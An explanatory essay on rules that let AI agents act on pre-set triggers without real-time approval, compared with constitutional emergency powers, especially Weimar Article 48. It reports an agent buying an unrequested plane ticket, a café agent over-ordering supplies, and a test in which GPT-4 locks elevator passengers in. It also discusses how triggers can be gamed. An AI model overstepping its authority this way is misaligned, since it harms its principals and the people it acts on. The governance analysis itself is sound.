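# Rules for when AI systems may act on pre-authorized triggers without real-time human approval

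## How pre-authorized action works, and why it is compared with emergency powers

A pre-authorization rule gives an AI system advance permission to take a stated kind of action if a stated condition occurs, without asking anyone at that moment. It can let software buy a ticket while the buyer is asleep, or cut an infected computer off from an office network before a technician has looked at it. Constitutions have contained similarly structured permissions since 1795. They let a president or a cabinet do in an emergency what the law otherwise forbids, and governments have used them often enough to leave a record of how they work out.

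These permissions are given to AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take actions such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. Most current agents are built around a large language model, which turns a request in ordinary language into a plan and the plan into calls to other software. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats agency as the degree to which a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments ..."

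The principal is the person or organization that grants an agent its authority and on whose behalf the agent acts. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, use the term more broadly, for everyone and everything in the chain from the human user to the tool, but they also trace all legitimate authority back to that user. They argue that whether the agent has permission is a new question each time it calls a tool. For example, an agent may have a valid password for a database but no authority to make a particular deletion.

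Shavit and colleagues give the example of a user who does not live in Japan and asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. Better training might have prevented this, as might an airline rule requiring human consent. The company that set up the agent could also have blocked it from acting without explicit approval.

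### Approving, watching, and reading the log

Explicit, real-time approval means that a human says yes or no to a particular action before it happens. Engineers describe this human as "in the loop". If the agent acts while a human watches and can step in, the human is "on the loop". In other cases, someone reviews the agent's actions only afterward, by reading the logs or running an audit.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), Baum and Laux distinguish approving from watching by the human's causal role. According to the summary of their taxonomy in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a human in the loop must contribute something for the process to produce any output. A human on the loop is outside the normal chain of events but can stop or change the output. On this account, reading logs afterwards also counts as watching, but the correction comes late.

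Each form of human oversight has drawbacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval of every decision as the strongest control but also the slowest, and says it tends to become rubber-stamping as volume rises. People monitoring a system become less attentive over time, and reviewing results in bulk works at any volume but finds harm to individuals late. The same work calls approval of each action "impossible by construction" for an agent that plans and acts across a long task. That seems too strong, since an agent can pause before every command, but the pauses use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Approving the whole plan at the start is faster but provides weaker control. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later command.

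Pre-authorization is permission given in advance for a class of actions, for use when a stated condition occurs. It moves the human yes from the action to the rule, and leaves open whether anyone watches while the agent acts. There is nothing exotic about this. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) observes that institutions already delegate authority by approving rules instead of every individual action, and gives the idea a formal shape, the "delegation envelope". An action *a* lies inside the envelope *D* only if it passes four tests at once:

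$$D = \{\, a : \sigma(a) \land \epsilon(a) \land \pi(a) \land \iota(a) \,\}$$

Roughly, the action must fit what the principal meant (the semantic test), the evidence must support it (evidentiary), the required steps must have taken place (procedural), and the organization's policy must allow it (institutional). The agent may act inside the envelope and must ask at its boundary. Outside it, the agent must refer the matter upwards or do nothing. Since an agent often has to infer from messy text whether the tests are met, a second version uses probabilities. The agent may act only if its confidence that all four tests hold reaches a threshold α(R(*a*)), where R(*a*) is the severity of the action and α never falls as severity rises. For example, an agent might be allowed to delete a temporary file on a good guess but need near-certainty to delete a patient's record.

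### The parts of a rule

In an invented example, a hospital has a network of 10,000 workstations, the ordinary computers at nursing stations, in the pharmacy and in the offices. Its security team works only by day, so an intruder who gets into one workstation at night may have hours to try to reach others from it. The hospital, as principal, therefore gives its security agent a rule. Between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., the agent may disconnect from the network any workstation that a detector judges compromised, without asking anyone.

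The trigger is the condition that lets the system act without asking for approval. Here the trigger is the detector flagging an intruder, not the intruder's actual presence, so the rule can fail when the detector is wrong. In a false alarm, the trigger fires although the situation it was written for is absent. For example, the detector flags an unusual software update as an attack, and a nurse loses access to the drug chart in the middle of a round. In a missed case, an intruder is present but the detector doesn't flag them. People can also cause these failures deliberately through threshold gaming, which means arranging facts or actions so that they fall on the convenient side of a trigger or limit. An intruder does this by keeping each step just too small for the detector to flag.

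A person, the agent itself or a separate program must judge whether the facts meet the trigger. The hospital uses a separate program, so the agent that acts does not decide whether it is permitted to. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) says the agent must not set its own bounds at run time. It says accountable humans must decide beforehand which actions need review and which they will never delegate, record those decisions, and revisit them.

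The permitted action is the disconnection of one workstation. The agent may not wipe the machine, lock the user's account or touch a server.

Expiry involves two time limits, one on the permission to act and one on each action, and a rule can have one without the other. Suppose the permission lapses at the end of each quarter unless the hospital renews it. This is a sunset clause, a provision that ends a power on a set date. Each disconnection also needs an end, such as 8 a.m., when the machine reconnects unless a technician has decided otherwise.

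Notice is the message that tells somebody what the agent has done. The hospital's agent alerts the technician on call and records the action in a log. Without the alert, the first person to learn of a disconnection is the nurse whose screen has stopped working.

Post-hoc review is the examination of an action after the fact by someone who can annul, approve or punish it. A technician who reads the log each morning but cannot change anything does not qualify as a reviewer. Ratification is later approval that makes an unauthorized or provisional act lawful, as when the agent disconnects a machine at 6:20 a.m., outside its authorized hours, and the head of security approves it at nine. If this happens every week and the head of security always approves it, the exception has become the ordinary way of acting, which is called normalization.

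Organizations have begun to put most of these parts into one document. Duet, in *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, describes a World Economic Forum template that records what an agent may do, in which contexts and under what conditions, and how it is overseen. As a warning, Duet cites Mona, an agent that ran a small café in Stockholm as an experiment and ordered large quantities of supplies that did not match its menu. Duet attributes failures like this partly to unclear boundaries and loose objectives.

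### Two real rules

A security product already on the market works much like the hospital rule. In August 2026 Microsoft described a function of its Defender software that isolates a workstation from the network without waiting for a human. At QNET, a direct-selling company, a user had opened a malicious file. Two detection engines raised alerts, the software selected isolation 102 seconds later, and the machine was cut off within 128 seconds of the alerts. The isolation ends automatically after a limited time. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains where security staff can find a list of automatic actions and release a machine once they have investigated.

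Microsoft puts the trigger's precision at 99 percent, so about one isolation in a hundred is a false alarm. Precision doesn't measure how many cases the trigger misses. The QNET story is a vendor's account of one success, so it is better evidence of how the rule is built than of how often it works.

The other rule covers shopping. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is the specification of a technical standard for purchases by AI agents. Google, which released this version in April 2026, gives the example of buying limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale, and the FIDO Alliance, the standards body that took the protocol over, describes the feature as meant for cases where speed or timing is critical. It works like this:

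1. The buyer reviews a set of constraints on a screen that no language model controls, and signs them. The result is an "open mandate". The buyer then leaves.
2. The agent finds the goods, assembles a specific purchase and signs a "closed mandate" for it with its own key.
3. The merchant checks the purchase against the constraints on what the agent may buy, and the company that holds the buyer's payment details checks the constraints on payment. Both must do so in conventional, deterministic code, even if they use AI elsewhere.
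4. Each check produces a signed receipt. In a dispute, mandates and receipts together show what the buyer authorized and what each party saw.

The recommended expiry is the shortest that still lets the agent finish the task. If a constraint remains unresolved, AP2's *Flow Examples* provide for an error message that brings the buyer back to give real-time approval in person. It looks awkward that the merchant is one of the deciders, since it profits when the purchase is approved.

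AI companies' "if-then commitments" are promises to add safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of capability. Like pre-authorized action, they depend on a condition set in advance, but they bind the company's own conduct and do not authorize an AI system to act.

### The same parts in a constitution

*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of *State of Emergency* by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, reports the broadest survey of emergency powers in constitutions. It defines an "emergency constitution" as the provisions that settle who can declare a state of emergency and under which conditions, who must approve it, and who then holds which powers. France was the first modern nation state to adopt such provisions, in 1795. Fewer than 60 percent of sovereign states had them in 1850, compared with about 90 percent today. By 2013, 171 countries had them.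 At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014, and at least 125 did so over COVID-19.

The United States is an exception because its constitution gives the president no express emergency powers. Congress has instead granted many by statute, as Goitein (2025) explains in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*.

Set beside the hospital rule, the constitutional provisions line up part by part. The figures are Bjørnskov and Voigt's, mostly for 2017.

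| Part | Hospital rule (invented) | Emergency constitutions |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The detector's verdict | War or aggression in 49% of them, internal security in 39%, national disaster in 38% |
| Decider | A separate program | The head of state in 81%, the whole cabinet in about 10% |
| Permitted action | Disconnection of one workstation | Suspension of rights in 69%; often also emergency decrees |
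| Expiry | End of the quarter; 8 a.m. for each disconnection | A set period, with the legislature's consent for any extension, in 36% |
| Notice | Alert to the technician on call | Approval by a second body in 56% |
| Review | Security staff, the next morning | Legislature or courts; no count over time exists |

An emergency decree is a measure with the force of law that an executive issues without prior consent of parliament.

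The comparison is imperfect in the row for notice. Bjørnskov and Voigt list six questions that they say every emergency constitution must answer, and none of them is about notice. The closest is the question of approval by a second body, which must be told of a measure before it can approve it. Some constitutions do treat notice separately. Germany's Weimar Constitution of 1919, for example, required the president to inform parliament of emergency measures without delay. Bjørnskov and Voigt's list also separates the person who declares the emergency from the person who uses the powers, just as the hospital separates the detector from the agent.

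The row for expiry is a warning against borrowing too quickly. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) makes the comparison with AI directly and proposes sunset clauses on the authority of AI systems to make decisions, "just as emergency State powers expire unless renewed." In most constitutions they do nothing of the kind. Only 19 percent set a period and left extensions to the legislature in 1979, and the later figure is still not much over a third. (Ordinary statutes may add limits that the survey does not count.)

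Bjørnskov and Voigt also score each constitution from 0 to 1 by how much freedom it leaves the executive in an emergency. Half the score reflects how easy it is to declare an emergency, and the other half reflects the powers that follow. Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31. But when Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined 853 declarations in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, they classed 115 (about 13 percent) as unlawful and found that autocratic governments were more likely to act unlawfully. Countries with equally strict wording can handle emergencies very differently, so the wording alone is a poor guide to what a rule will do.

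### Where the comparison holds and where it strains

The comparison is worth taking seriously mainly because in both cases someone grants authority before knowing the facts. The people who draft an emergency clause cannot describe the next emergency, just as the hospital cannot describe the next attack. Drafters can keep the trigger narrow and risk missing what they did not foresee, or they can widen it. Constitution drafters have widened it over time, and the share of constitutions with emergency provisions that named "general danger" as a ground rose from about 17 percent in 1950 to 26 percent in 2017. The share that named national disaster rose from 7 to 38 percent.

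Emergency powers and pre-authorized action also both respond to time pressure. Many scholars have argued that courts should postpone their review in an emergency because speed matters most then, and Microsoft gives the same reason for isolating a machine before an analyst has seen it. Bjørnskov and Voigt note that some actor must still decide whether a condition is met, however exactly it is defined.

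Unlike the hospital rule, constitutions require a person to decide that an event warrants emergency powers. In *The Determinants of Emergency Constitutions*, an earlier draft of the survey, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2015) imagine an emergency that begins automatically when an earthquake exceeds 6 on the Richter scale, but say they know of no such mechanism anywhere. Because the hospital rule is automatic, it doesn't depend on a politician who may be tempted to see an emergency where there is none, but anyone who learns what the detector looks for might be able to exploit it.

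The difference in scale weakens the comparison more. If the detector checks each workstation once an hour through an eight-hour night, it produces 80,000 verdicts, while the whole data set on unlawful emergencies contains 853 declarations. Neither a parliament nor a security team could review verdicts at that rate. Agents that create further agents make the problem worse, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that they can do so "at machine speed and in numbers no principal could review." But repetition also makes the trigger easier to correct. The hospital can count its false alarms within weeks and adjust the trigger, while a country may see only a handful of emergencies in a generation, no two of them alike.

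The hospital also has more control over its agent than a parliament has over a president. It can log everything the agent does and withdraw its permission in a minute. A president in an emergency may command the police and the army, and some leaders have dissolved the legislature that was supposed to oversee them. As of 2017, only 15 percent of constitutions with emergency provisions expressly forbade dissolving the legislature during an emergency. Being able to switch the agent off is a real difference, but it doesn't help when no one is reading the alerts.

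The two cases differ most clearly in their incentives. Emergencies tempt politicians because they bring extra power, though elections, courts and reputation restrain them to some extent. A detector gains nothing by finding a workstation compromised, although the hospital may gain from a loose trigger if it can then employ fewer people at night. An agent also has nothing to lose. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents do not inherently respond to career or reputational incentives, or face penalties as human decision makers do, and Duet makes the same point about legal accountability. A penalty for a wrongful disconnection can therefore deter only if it falls on a person or an organization. Shavit and colleagues likewise conclude that at least one human or corporate entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an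 agent causes.

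## Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution, 1919–1933

The Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, lasted from 1919 to 1933. Article 48 of its constitution authorized the president in advance to take emergency measures without first asking parliament. Two presidents used it more than two hundred times, first against uprisings and inflation, then to enact budgets, and finally to suspend civil rights for Hitler's government. Yet the clause had most of the safeguards in the hospital rule. The president had to notify parliament of any measure, and parliament could cancel it by a simple majority. The clause is more instructive than one without safeguards because its safeguards stopped working.

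### The text and the missing law

Under the constitution, a chancellor headed the government and needed the confidence of the Reichstag, the national parliament. Voters were to elect a president directly. Endo (2024) recounts in *Artikel 48 der Weimarer Verfassung* that Hugo Preuß, who drafted the constitution, thought the threat of civil war called for a government as free to act as possible.

Article 48 allowed the president to act if "public security and order" in Germany were considerably disturbed or endangered. The constitution did not define those words more precisely, and the president judged whether they applied.

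The permitted action was almost as open as the trigger. The president could take whatever measures were necessary to restore security and order, if need be with armed force, and could temporarily suspend seven rights: personal liberty, the inviolability of the home, the privacy of post and telephone, free expression, assembly, association and property. The words "if need be" came late in the drafting. An earlier version tied the president's intervention to the use of troops. *Die Reichstagsbrandverordnung* (Raithel and Strenge, 2000) explains that the softer wording allowed non-military measures, which opened the way to emergency decrees.

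The constitution set four checks on this power. The chancellor or a minister had to countersign each measure. The president had to inform the Reichstag without delay and withdraw the measure if a majority there demanded it. A national statute was to settle the details.

Article 48 set no expiry date for emergency measures. The suspension of rights was supposed to be temporary, but other measures could remain in force. In March 1931 the president repealed seven decrees from 1923 and 1924, including one on minting small coins. *Ausnahmezustand und Notverordnungen* (Reichstagsprotokolle), the Reichstag's index entry on emergency decrees, lists them together.

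The Reichstag never passed the promised statute. In 1923 Preuß saw no hurry, because a statute would restrict the president and he thought the times too dangerous for that. Carl Schmitt, a conservative legal theorist, read the president's powers broadly, but at a conference of constitutional lawyers in Jena in 1924 he warned that the constitution's other controls would lose their meaning if parliament put the law off indefinitely. He and a colleague, Erwin Jacobi, mainly argued there that the president could depart from rule-of-law provisions of the constitution to save its "political substance", according to *The state of emergency in the Weimar Republic* (2010). Few of the lawyers accepted that argument, but most agreed with them that the statute was urgent.

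By May 1925 Preuß had changed his mind. He wrote that an exception this severe must never be interpreted broadly, or a provision meant to protect the constitutional order would undermine it. Endo connects the change with several years of doubtful practice and with the election of Paul von Hindenburg, a retired field marshal, as president that April. Preuß died in October. Hindenburg then resisted any statutory limit on his powers, and Raithel and Strenge count his resistance among the main reasons the law failed. Archivportal-D's catalogue entry *Artikel 48 der Reichsverfassung* lists his letter to the chancellor of 22 November 1926 in the Chancellery's file on the subject.

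Officials had no statute to work from, so they used a model decree that the justice ministry drew up in 1919. It contained standard paragraphs that suspended the seven rights, transferred executive power, raised penalties and set up special courts. Governments combined these paragraphs to write their own decrees. The model made emergency decrees quick to write but did not limit when a president could issue one.

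### Ebert's decrees

Friedrich Ebert, a Social Democrat and the republic's first president, used Article 48 more often than expected for an emergency clause. The usual figure is 136 emergency decrees from 1919 to 1923, given by Morsey (1992) in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*. Stibbe (2024), in *From the Wartime State of Siege to Weimar's Early Years*, counts 50 in 1919, some of them under a provisional law that preceded the constitution, and 70 from 1920 to 1923, for a total of 120. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's encyclopedia entry *Article 48* gives 63 uses in 1923–24 alone. These totals cover different periods and possibly different kinds of decree, so 136 is best treated as an order of magnitude. Even the lower total of 120 exceeds the number Hindenburg issued in the three years usually cited as the example of abuse.

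Many of Ebert's decrees covered small areas, several of them a single rural district. The city of Leipzig spent most of a year under successive states of siege. Two decrees, in January and April 1920, covered large parts of northern and central Germany. After army commanders had used extraordinary tribunals to condemn communist insurgents to death, the government decided that April that civilian officials should keep executive power in an emergency, and it followed this policy until the autumn of 1923.

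In 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, the currency collapsed, and Bavaria's government declared its own state of emergency. Ebert placed the whole country under a military state of emergency on 26 September. Weeks later the army marched into Saxony and Thuringia to depose left-wing state governments that included communists. The Social Democrats left the national cabinet in protest because it had not acted as forcefully against Bavaria's right-wing government.

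Ebert also extended the trigger from riots to economic problems. The decrees that Hindenburg repealed in 1931 included Ebert's orders on the surrender of foreign assets, payments connected with reparations, and tax relief. If hyperinflation is accepted as a threat to public order comparable to a riot, it is hard to name an economic problem that could not meet the trigger. Legal theory changed with practice. In 1921 Schmitt held that the president's "measures" could never be acts of legislation. By 1924 he accepted decrees as measures, though he still denied that the president had a general power to legislate.

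The Reichstag could also hand over power quickly by passing an enabling act, a statute that lends the government some of parliament's power to legislate. It passed two such acts, in October and December 1923, each with a two-thirds majority, and could repeal either at any time. The first was to lapse when the government or its party composition changed, and on 31 March 1924 at the latest. The second expired on 15 February 1924 and required ministers to consult a committee of fifteen deputies before each decree. Governments issued 45 decrees under the first and 68 under the second, including one that overturned the eight-hour working day.

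Stibbe argues that such time-limited grants of power could strengthen parliament, and that the greater danger came from emergency powers that the executive could use without prior consent and defend by dissolving the legislature. The grants allowed the government to act at a comparable speed, with 45 decrees issued under the first act in three weeks.

The government lifted the military state of emergency in February 1924, and for the next several years presidents used Article 48 only to repeal old decrees, according to Raithel and Strenge. An index entry in the Reichstagsprotokolle lists four decrees from October 1924 to October 1926, all of them repeals.

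### July 1930

The clause came back into use in a budget dispute. The Great Depression had caused a deficit, and Chancellor Heinrich Brüning, who led a minority government, wanted to raise taxes to cover it. The vote counts come from *July 1930*, a chronology by Weimarer Republik e.V., an association devoted to the republic's history.

1. On 16 July the Reichstag rejected Brüning's bill by 256 votes to 193. Hindenburg issued it the same day, in modified form, as an emergency decree.
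2. On 18 July the Reichstag annulled the decree by 236 votes to 221, on a motion by the Social Democrats.
3. At Brüning's request, Hindenburg immediately dissolved the Reichstag.
4. On 26 July, with no Reichstag in existence, Hindenburg reissued the measures in modified form as a new decree, which also put the budget itself into effect.

Every formal step had some basis in the constitution's text. The president could issue measures, the Reichstag could annul them, and under Article 25 the president could dissolve the Reichstag so long as an election followed within 60 days. But Article 48 had not been used before to enact a bill that the Reichstag had just voted down. A lost vote prompted the decree, although the trigger was supposed to be a danger to public order.

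Officials seem to have considered the decree and the dissolution together. The Chancellery's file for 1930 contains a professor's legal opinion on the use of Article 48 and the dissolution of the Reichstag as a single subject.

The election took place on 14 September, 58 days after the dissolution. The Nazis rose from 12 seats to 107 and the Communists also gained, so a majority for ordinary legislation became even harder to form. Over the next two years, decrees came to outnumber statutes.

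| Year | Days the Reichstag sat | Statutes | Article 48 decrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 94 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 41 | 34 | 44 |
| 1932 | 13 | 5 | 60 |

Most accounts repeat these figures. Schneider (1953), in an early study of how the Enabling Act of 1933 came about, also gives 98 statutes for 1930 but only 42 decrees for 1931. The Reichstag's index supports the lower number, which does not change the trend. It lists 42 decrees dated 1931, two of which only repealed earlier ones.

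The index also suggests what counted as an emergency by then. Some decrees covered bank holidays and political violence, as one would expect in the banking crisis of 1931. Others covered a fee for trips abroad, the screening of foreign films, and fertilizer and seed for the spring planting. A decree of 29 March 1932 authorized the nation's revenue and spending for the following three months.

### Why the Reichstag stopped annulling decrees

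The Reichstag kept its power to annul, and deputies kept trying to use it. Communists, Nazis and the right-wing German National People's Party introduced motion after motion. After July 1930 they lost the votes, and by wide margins, as the Reichstagsprotokolle show:

| Decree | Against annulment | For annulment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy and finances, 1 December 1930 | 292 | 254 |
| Economy and finances, 5 June 1931 | 334 | 233 |
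| State and local budgets, 24 August 1931 | 321 | 237 |
| Economy and political violence, 6 October 1931 | 302 | 246 |

A motion against all emergency decrees issued since February 1931 failed by 335 to 233. When deputies introduced motions against the large decree of 8 December 1931, a majority voted 289 to 252 to send them to a committee.

The Social Democrats had moved the successful annulment in July 1930, and with 143 seats in the new Reichstag they could have reversed any of these results. But another annulment would probably lead to another dissolution and election, in which the Nazis might well gain again. The Social Democrats also governed Prussia, by far the largest German state, in coalition with Brüning's Centre Party, and did not want to lose that position. So they tolerated the decrees and tried to soften them. After the decree of October 1931, for example, Rudolf Breitscheid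 and his Social Democratic colleagues introduced a bill to amend its rules on unemployment, pensions and the courts.

The same fear had already influenced the party in 1923. Eduard Bernstein, one of its veterans, defended the second enabling act by arguing that the only alternative was to dissolve the Reichstag, which would mean a midwinter election campaign and up to sixty days of rule under Article 48. The party disliked this temporary grant of power but accepted it because the president could otherwise act with no parliament in session.

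The design was flawed because the president could dissolve the Reichstag, the body that reviewed his measures, with immediate effect. Schmitt had noticed in 1924 that after a dissolution nobody could demand the withdrawal of a measure, because the standing committee that remained between parliaments had no such power. A president who lost a vote could therefore dissolve the Reichstag and act without supervision for up to 60 days. The equivalent in the hospital would be a security agent permitted to disconnect the workstation that the technician uses to review the agent's actions.

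The clause also wrongly put the burden of assembling a majority on a decree's opponents. Unlike a bill, which needs majority support to pass, an Article 48 decree stood unless a majority opposed it. A government could therefore rule with minority support as long as its opponents were divided or afraid, and in 1931 they were both. Communists and Nazis voted together to annul the decree, but they agreed on nothing that could have replaced it.

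The countersignature requirement failed less visibly. It was meant to require independent judgments from the president and a minister who answered to the Reichstag. But in July 1930 the chancellor who had to countersign the decree had asked for it himself. From then on, chancellors needed the president's decrees to keep their governments going, so they had little reason to refuse to sign. The notice requirement, whatever its value, worked throughout, and the index shows the decrees arriving at the Reichstag one after another.

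### Prussia and the court

On 20 July 1932 the next chancellor, Franz von Papen, used an Article 48 decree to dismiss Prussia's Social Democrat-led government. Hindenburg signed the decree and made Papen commissioner for Prussia. The stated reason was that the state government could not or would not control political violence. A separate decree the same day imposed a state of emergency on the Berlin region.

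The Prussian ministers took the case to the State Court in Leipzig, which handled disputes between the national government and the states. The court ruled on 25 October, more than three months later. It found that Prussia had not failed in its duties toward the nation, and that the deposed ministers still represented Prussia in the upper house. But it let Papen, as commissioner, keep control of the Prussian administration, including the ministries and the police, as a temporary measure to restore order.

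According to an article in the legal magazine JUSTICE, the court was a weak check for two reasons. It was not a constitutional court with full powers of review, and prominent theorists, above all Schmitt, argued that the president was the guardian of the constitution and so not subject to judicial review. The delay must have mattered too. By October the commissioner had been running Prussia for three months, and to restore the old government, the court would have needed someone to enforce its judgment against the president and the army.

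### The Reichstag Fire Decree and the Enabling Act

Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933 and dissolved the Reichstag two days later. On 27 February, six days before the election, the Reichstag building burned. The next day Hindenburg signed the Decree for the Protection of People and State, now known as the Reichstag Fire Decree.

The Reichstag Fire Decree of February 1933 largely followed earlier decrees in form. Its first paragraph suspended all seven rights that Article 48 allowed the president to suspend "until further notice", using standard wording from the 1919 template that Ebert's decrees had repeated. Wilhelm Frick, the interior minister, cited the Berlin decree of July 1932 to his cabinet colleagues as a precedent. He countersigned the new decree along with Hitler and the justice minister. Over the previous two years, as a Nazi deputy, Frick had introduced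 motions to annul Brüning's decrees.

The second paragraph of the Reichstag Fire Decree allowed the national government to temporarily assume a state's powers if the state did not take the measures necessary to restore security and order. Raithel and Strenge call this a double authorization, because the national government could both take over a state and decide whether a takeover was necessary. Within weeks, the government had used the paragraph, together with pressure from Nazi stormtroopers in the streets, to replace the state governments that the party did not yet control.

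The decree's stated purpose was defence against "communist acts of violence", but police used it against Social Democrats from the start, and later against church groups and even opponents of vaccination. The suspension of rights lasted until 1945. Raithel and Strenge stress that the decree's aims and limitless application broke clearly with the past, but that its familiar form helped it look legal. Morsey counts it among 20 Article 48 decrees issued between 30 January and 23 March 1933. For most of that time there was no Reichstag that could have annulled them.

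The Enabling Act of 24 March 1933, which people often confuse with Article 48, was a separate statute that amended the constitution. The Reichstag passed it on 23 March by 444 votes to 94, well above the necessary two-thirds. The vote was not free. The government had cancelled the Communists' 81 seats, and some Social Democratic deputies were in custody or in hiding. The Social Democrats who attended all voted no.

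The Enabling Act of 1933 let the cabinet make laws, including laws that changed the constitution, without the approval of the Reichstag or the president. Article 48 had given the cabinet less power, because a decree needed the president's signature and the Reichstag could in theory demand its repeal.

*Ermächtigungsgesetze von 1914 bis 1933 und die SPD* (2014), a paper by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), lists twelve enabling acts. The 1933 act had the same name and style as the earlier ones. Its expiry date, 1 April 1937, helped make it look like them but constrained nobody. The Allies eventually repealed the act.

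### The clause or the missing majority

According to a rival account, the trouble in 1930 was that parliament had no majority willing to govern, and Article 48 merely filled the gap. The timing supports this account. The clause was unused in 1926 and was the basis for sixty decrees in 1932, but its wording was the same in both years, so the wording alone cannot explain the change. Endo goes further and concludes that without such powers the republic would have ended sooner.

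Ebert issued at least 120 decrees under Article 48, although he often had a parliament that could act. In October 1923 more than two-thirds of the Reichstag were willing to pass an enabling act, yet Article 48 decrees continued that autumn. The lack of a majority therefore doesn't seem to have been the main cause of decrees. A loose trigger evidently gets used even when the ordinary route is open, because a decree is faster and the text doesn't forbid it.

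But Ebert's use of Article 48 is also evidence against blaming the clause alone. His decrees did not disable the Reichstag. He issued them in agreement with governments that parliament supported or at least accepted, never used one to help a chancellor override the Reichstag's rejection of a bill, and stopped issuing them when the crisis passed. Several minority cabinets in the mid-1920s bargained for votes instead of using Article 48.

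The lack of a Reichstag majority explains the timing of the decrees' return better than Article 48 does, but Article 48 explains how Brüning responded. Without it, a chancellor who lost a budget vote by 63 votes would have had to negotiate with the parties or resign. Brüning made no serious attempt to negotiate because he could enact the budget by decree. The dissolution that protected his decree then produced a Reichstag in which a majority was even harder to find, so the lack of a majority, which the rival account treats as the cause, was partly a result of using Article 48. It is hard to know how large that part was, because an election was due by 1932 anyway and the Depression would probably have strengthened the extreme parties whenever it was held.

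Ebert's decrees also made Brüning's easier to defend, because by 1930 an economic decree had many precedents. An index entry in the Reichstagsprotokolle records that deputies debating the clause discussed how many Article 48 decrees presidents had already issued and how many of them concerned finance. Ebert had been careful about whose consent he obtained, but the text of Article 48 did not require his successor to be.

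### What later constitutions changed

West Germany's Basic Law of 1949, written with this history in mind, gave the president little power of his own and no equivalent of Article 48. It also addressed the problem of the missing majority through the constructive vote of no confidence. Parliament can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor, so parties united only in opposition cannot bring a government down. Articles 79 and 80 rule out enabling acts of the old kind. Parliament can still authorize ministers to issue regulations, but the statute must specify their content, purpose and scope. The emergency laws West Germany added in 1968 gave parliament a central role.

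South Korea's 1948 constitution borrowed from Article 48 but moved the burden of finding a majority from a decree's opponents to the president. The president could issue emergency decrees only if there was no time to summon the National Assembly, and the Assembly then had to approve them as soon as possible or they lapsed.

Article 16 of France's 1958 constitution also lets the president rule by decree, but only if two conditions are both met: a grave and immediate threat to the nation or its institutions, and an interruption in the regular functioning of the constitutional authorities. A lost budget vote would meet neither condition. The president must first consult the prime minister, the heads of both houses and the Constitutional Council, and the measures must aim to restore normal government as soon as possible. Above all, the president may not dissolve the National Assembly while using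 these powers, which rules out what Brüning and Hindenburg did in July 1930.

Article 16 of the French constitution left the president to decide when the emergency was over. Charles de Gaulle invoked it in April 1961 against a generals' putsch in Algiers. The putsch collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until the end of September. Under a 2008 amendment, the head of either house of parliament or sixty of its members can ask the Constitutional Council after 30 days whether the conditions for using the powers still hold. After 60 days the Council must examine the question without being asked, and it publishes its opinion.

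## Setting the condition that permits action

Article 48 allowed emergency measures when public order was in danger, and by 1932 governments were using it to justify decrees on foreign films and spring fertilizer. A more exact condition would have excluded most of these decrees, but exact conditions fail in other ways. Whoever writes a trigger for an AI agent must also decide how sure the agent has to be before it acts without approval, and that depends on more than how dangerous the threat is.

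### Exact rules and open standards

The hospital could let its agent disconnect a workstation when "the detector's score exceeds 0.9" or when "there is a serious threat to the network". Lawyers call the first kind of condition a rule and the second a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, whereas a standard gets its content only when somebody applies it to a case. Rules therefore take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is worth the extra drafting when the same question comes up often. That favors a rule for the hospital, whose detector runs all night. It also helps explain why constitutions rely on phrases like "public security and order" for emergencies, which are rare.

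An exact rule misfires in cases its drafters did not foresee. Suppose the hospital buys imaging software that copies large files between workstations overnight. The detector was trained on traffic from before the purchase, so it gives the copying a score of 0.95, and the agent follows its rule and cuts off the radiology department. An intruder with a stolen but valid password may score only 0.4, too low to trigger the rule.

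A standard could cover both cases, since a sensible reader would see that the copying is harmless and the stolen password isn't. But the outcome then depends on the reader. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, ran an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. A passenger mentioned a lockdown over a deadly virus, and then a couple got in and asked for the lobby. The model locked them in the elevator to keep them safe, which was one possible reading of the law. When it was told later that some time had passed, it let them out on the ground that holding them longer risked doing more harm than good, which was another possible reading.

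In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) cite a study by Clifford and colleagues in which different executors of the same "constitution", a list of written principles for an AI system, agreed only 73 percent of the time. Dong and colleagues propose measuring ambiguity by asking a varied group of people whether a text permits each of a set of hard cases. If $\bar{x}$ is the average answer, from 0 for no to 1 for yes, the disagreement on a case is $4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})$. Before giving an agent the phrase "serious threat", the hospital could ask ten of its staff to apply it to hard cases. A case that splits them five to five would score 1, and a nine-to-one split would score 0.36.

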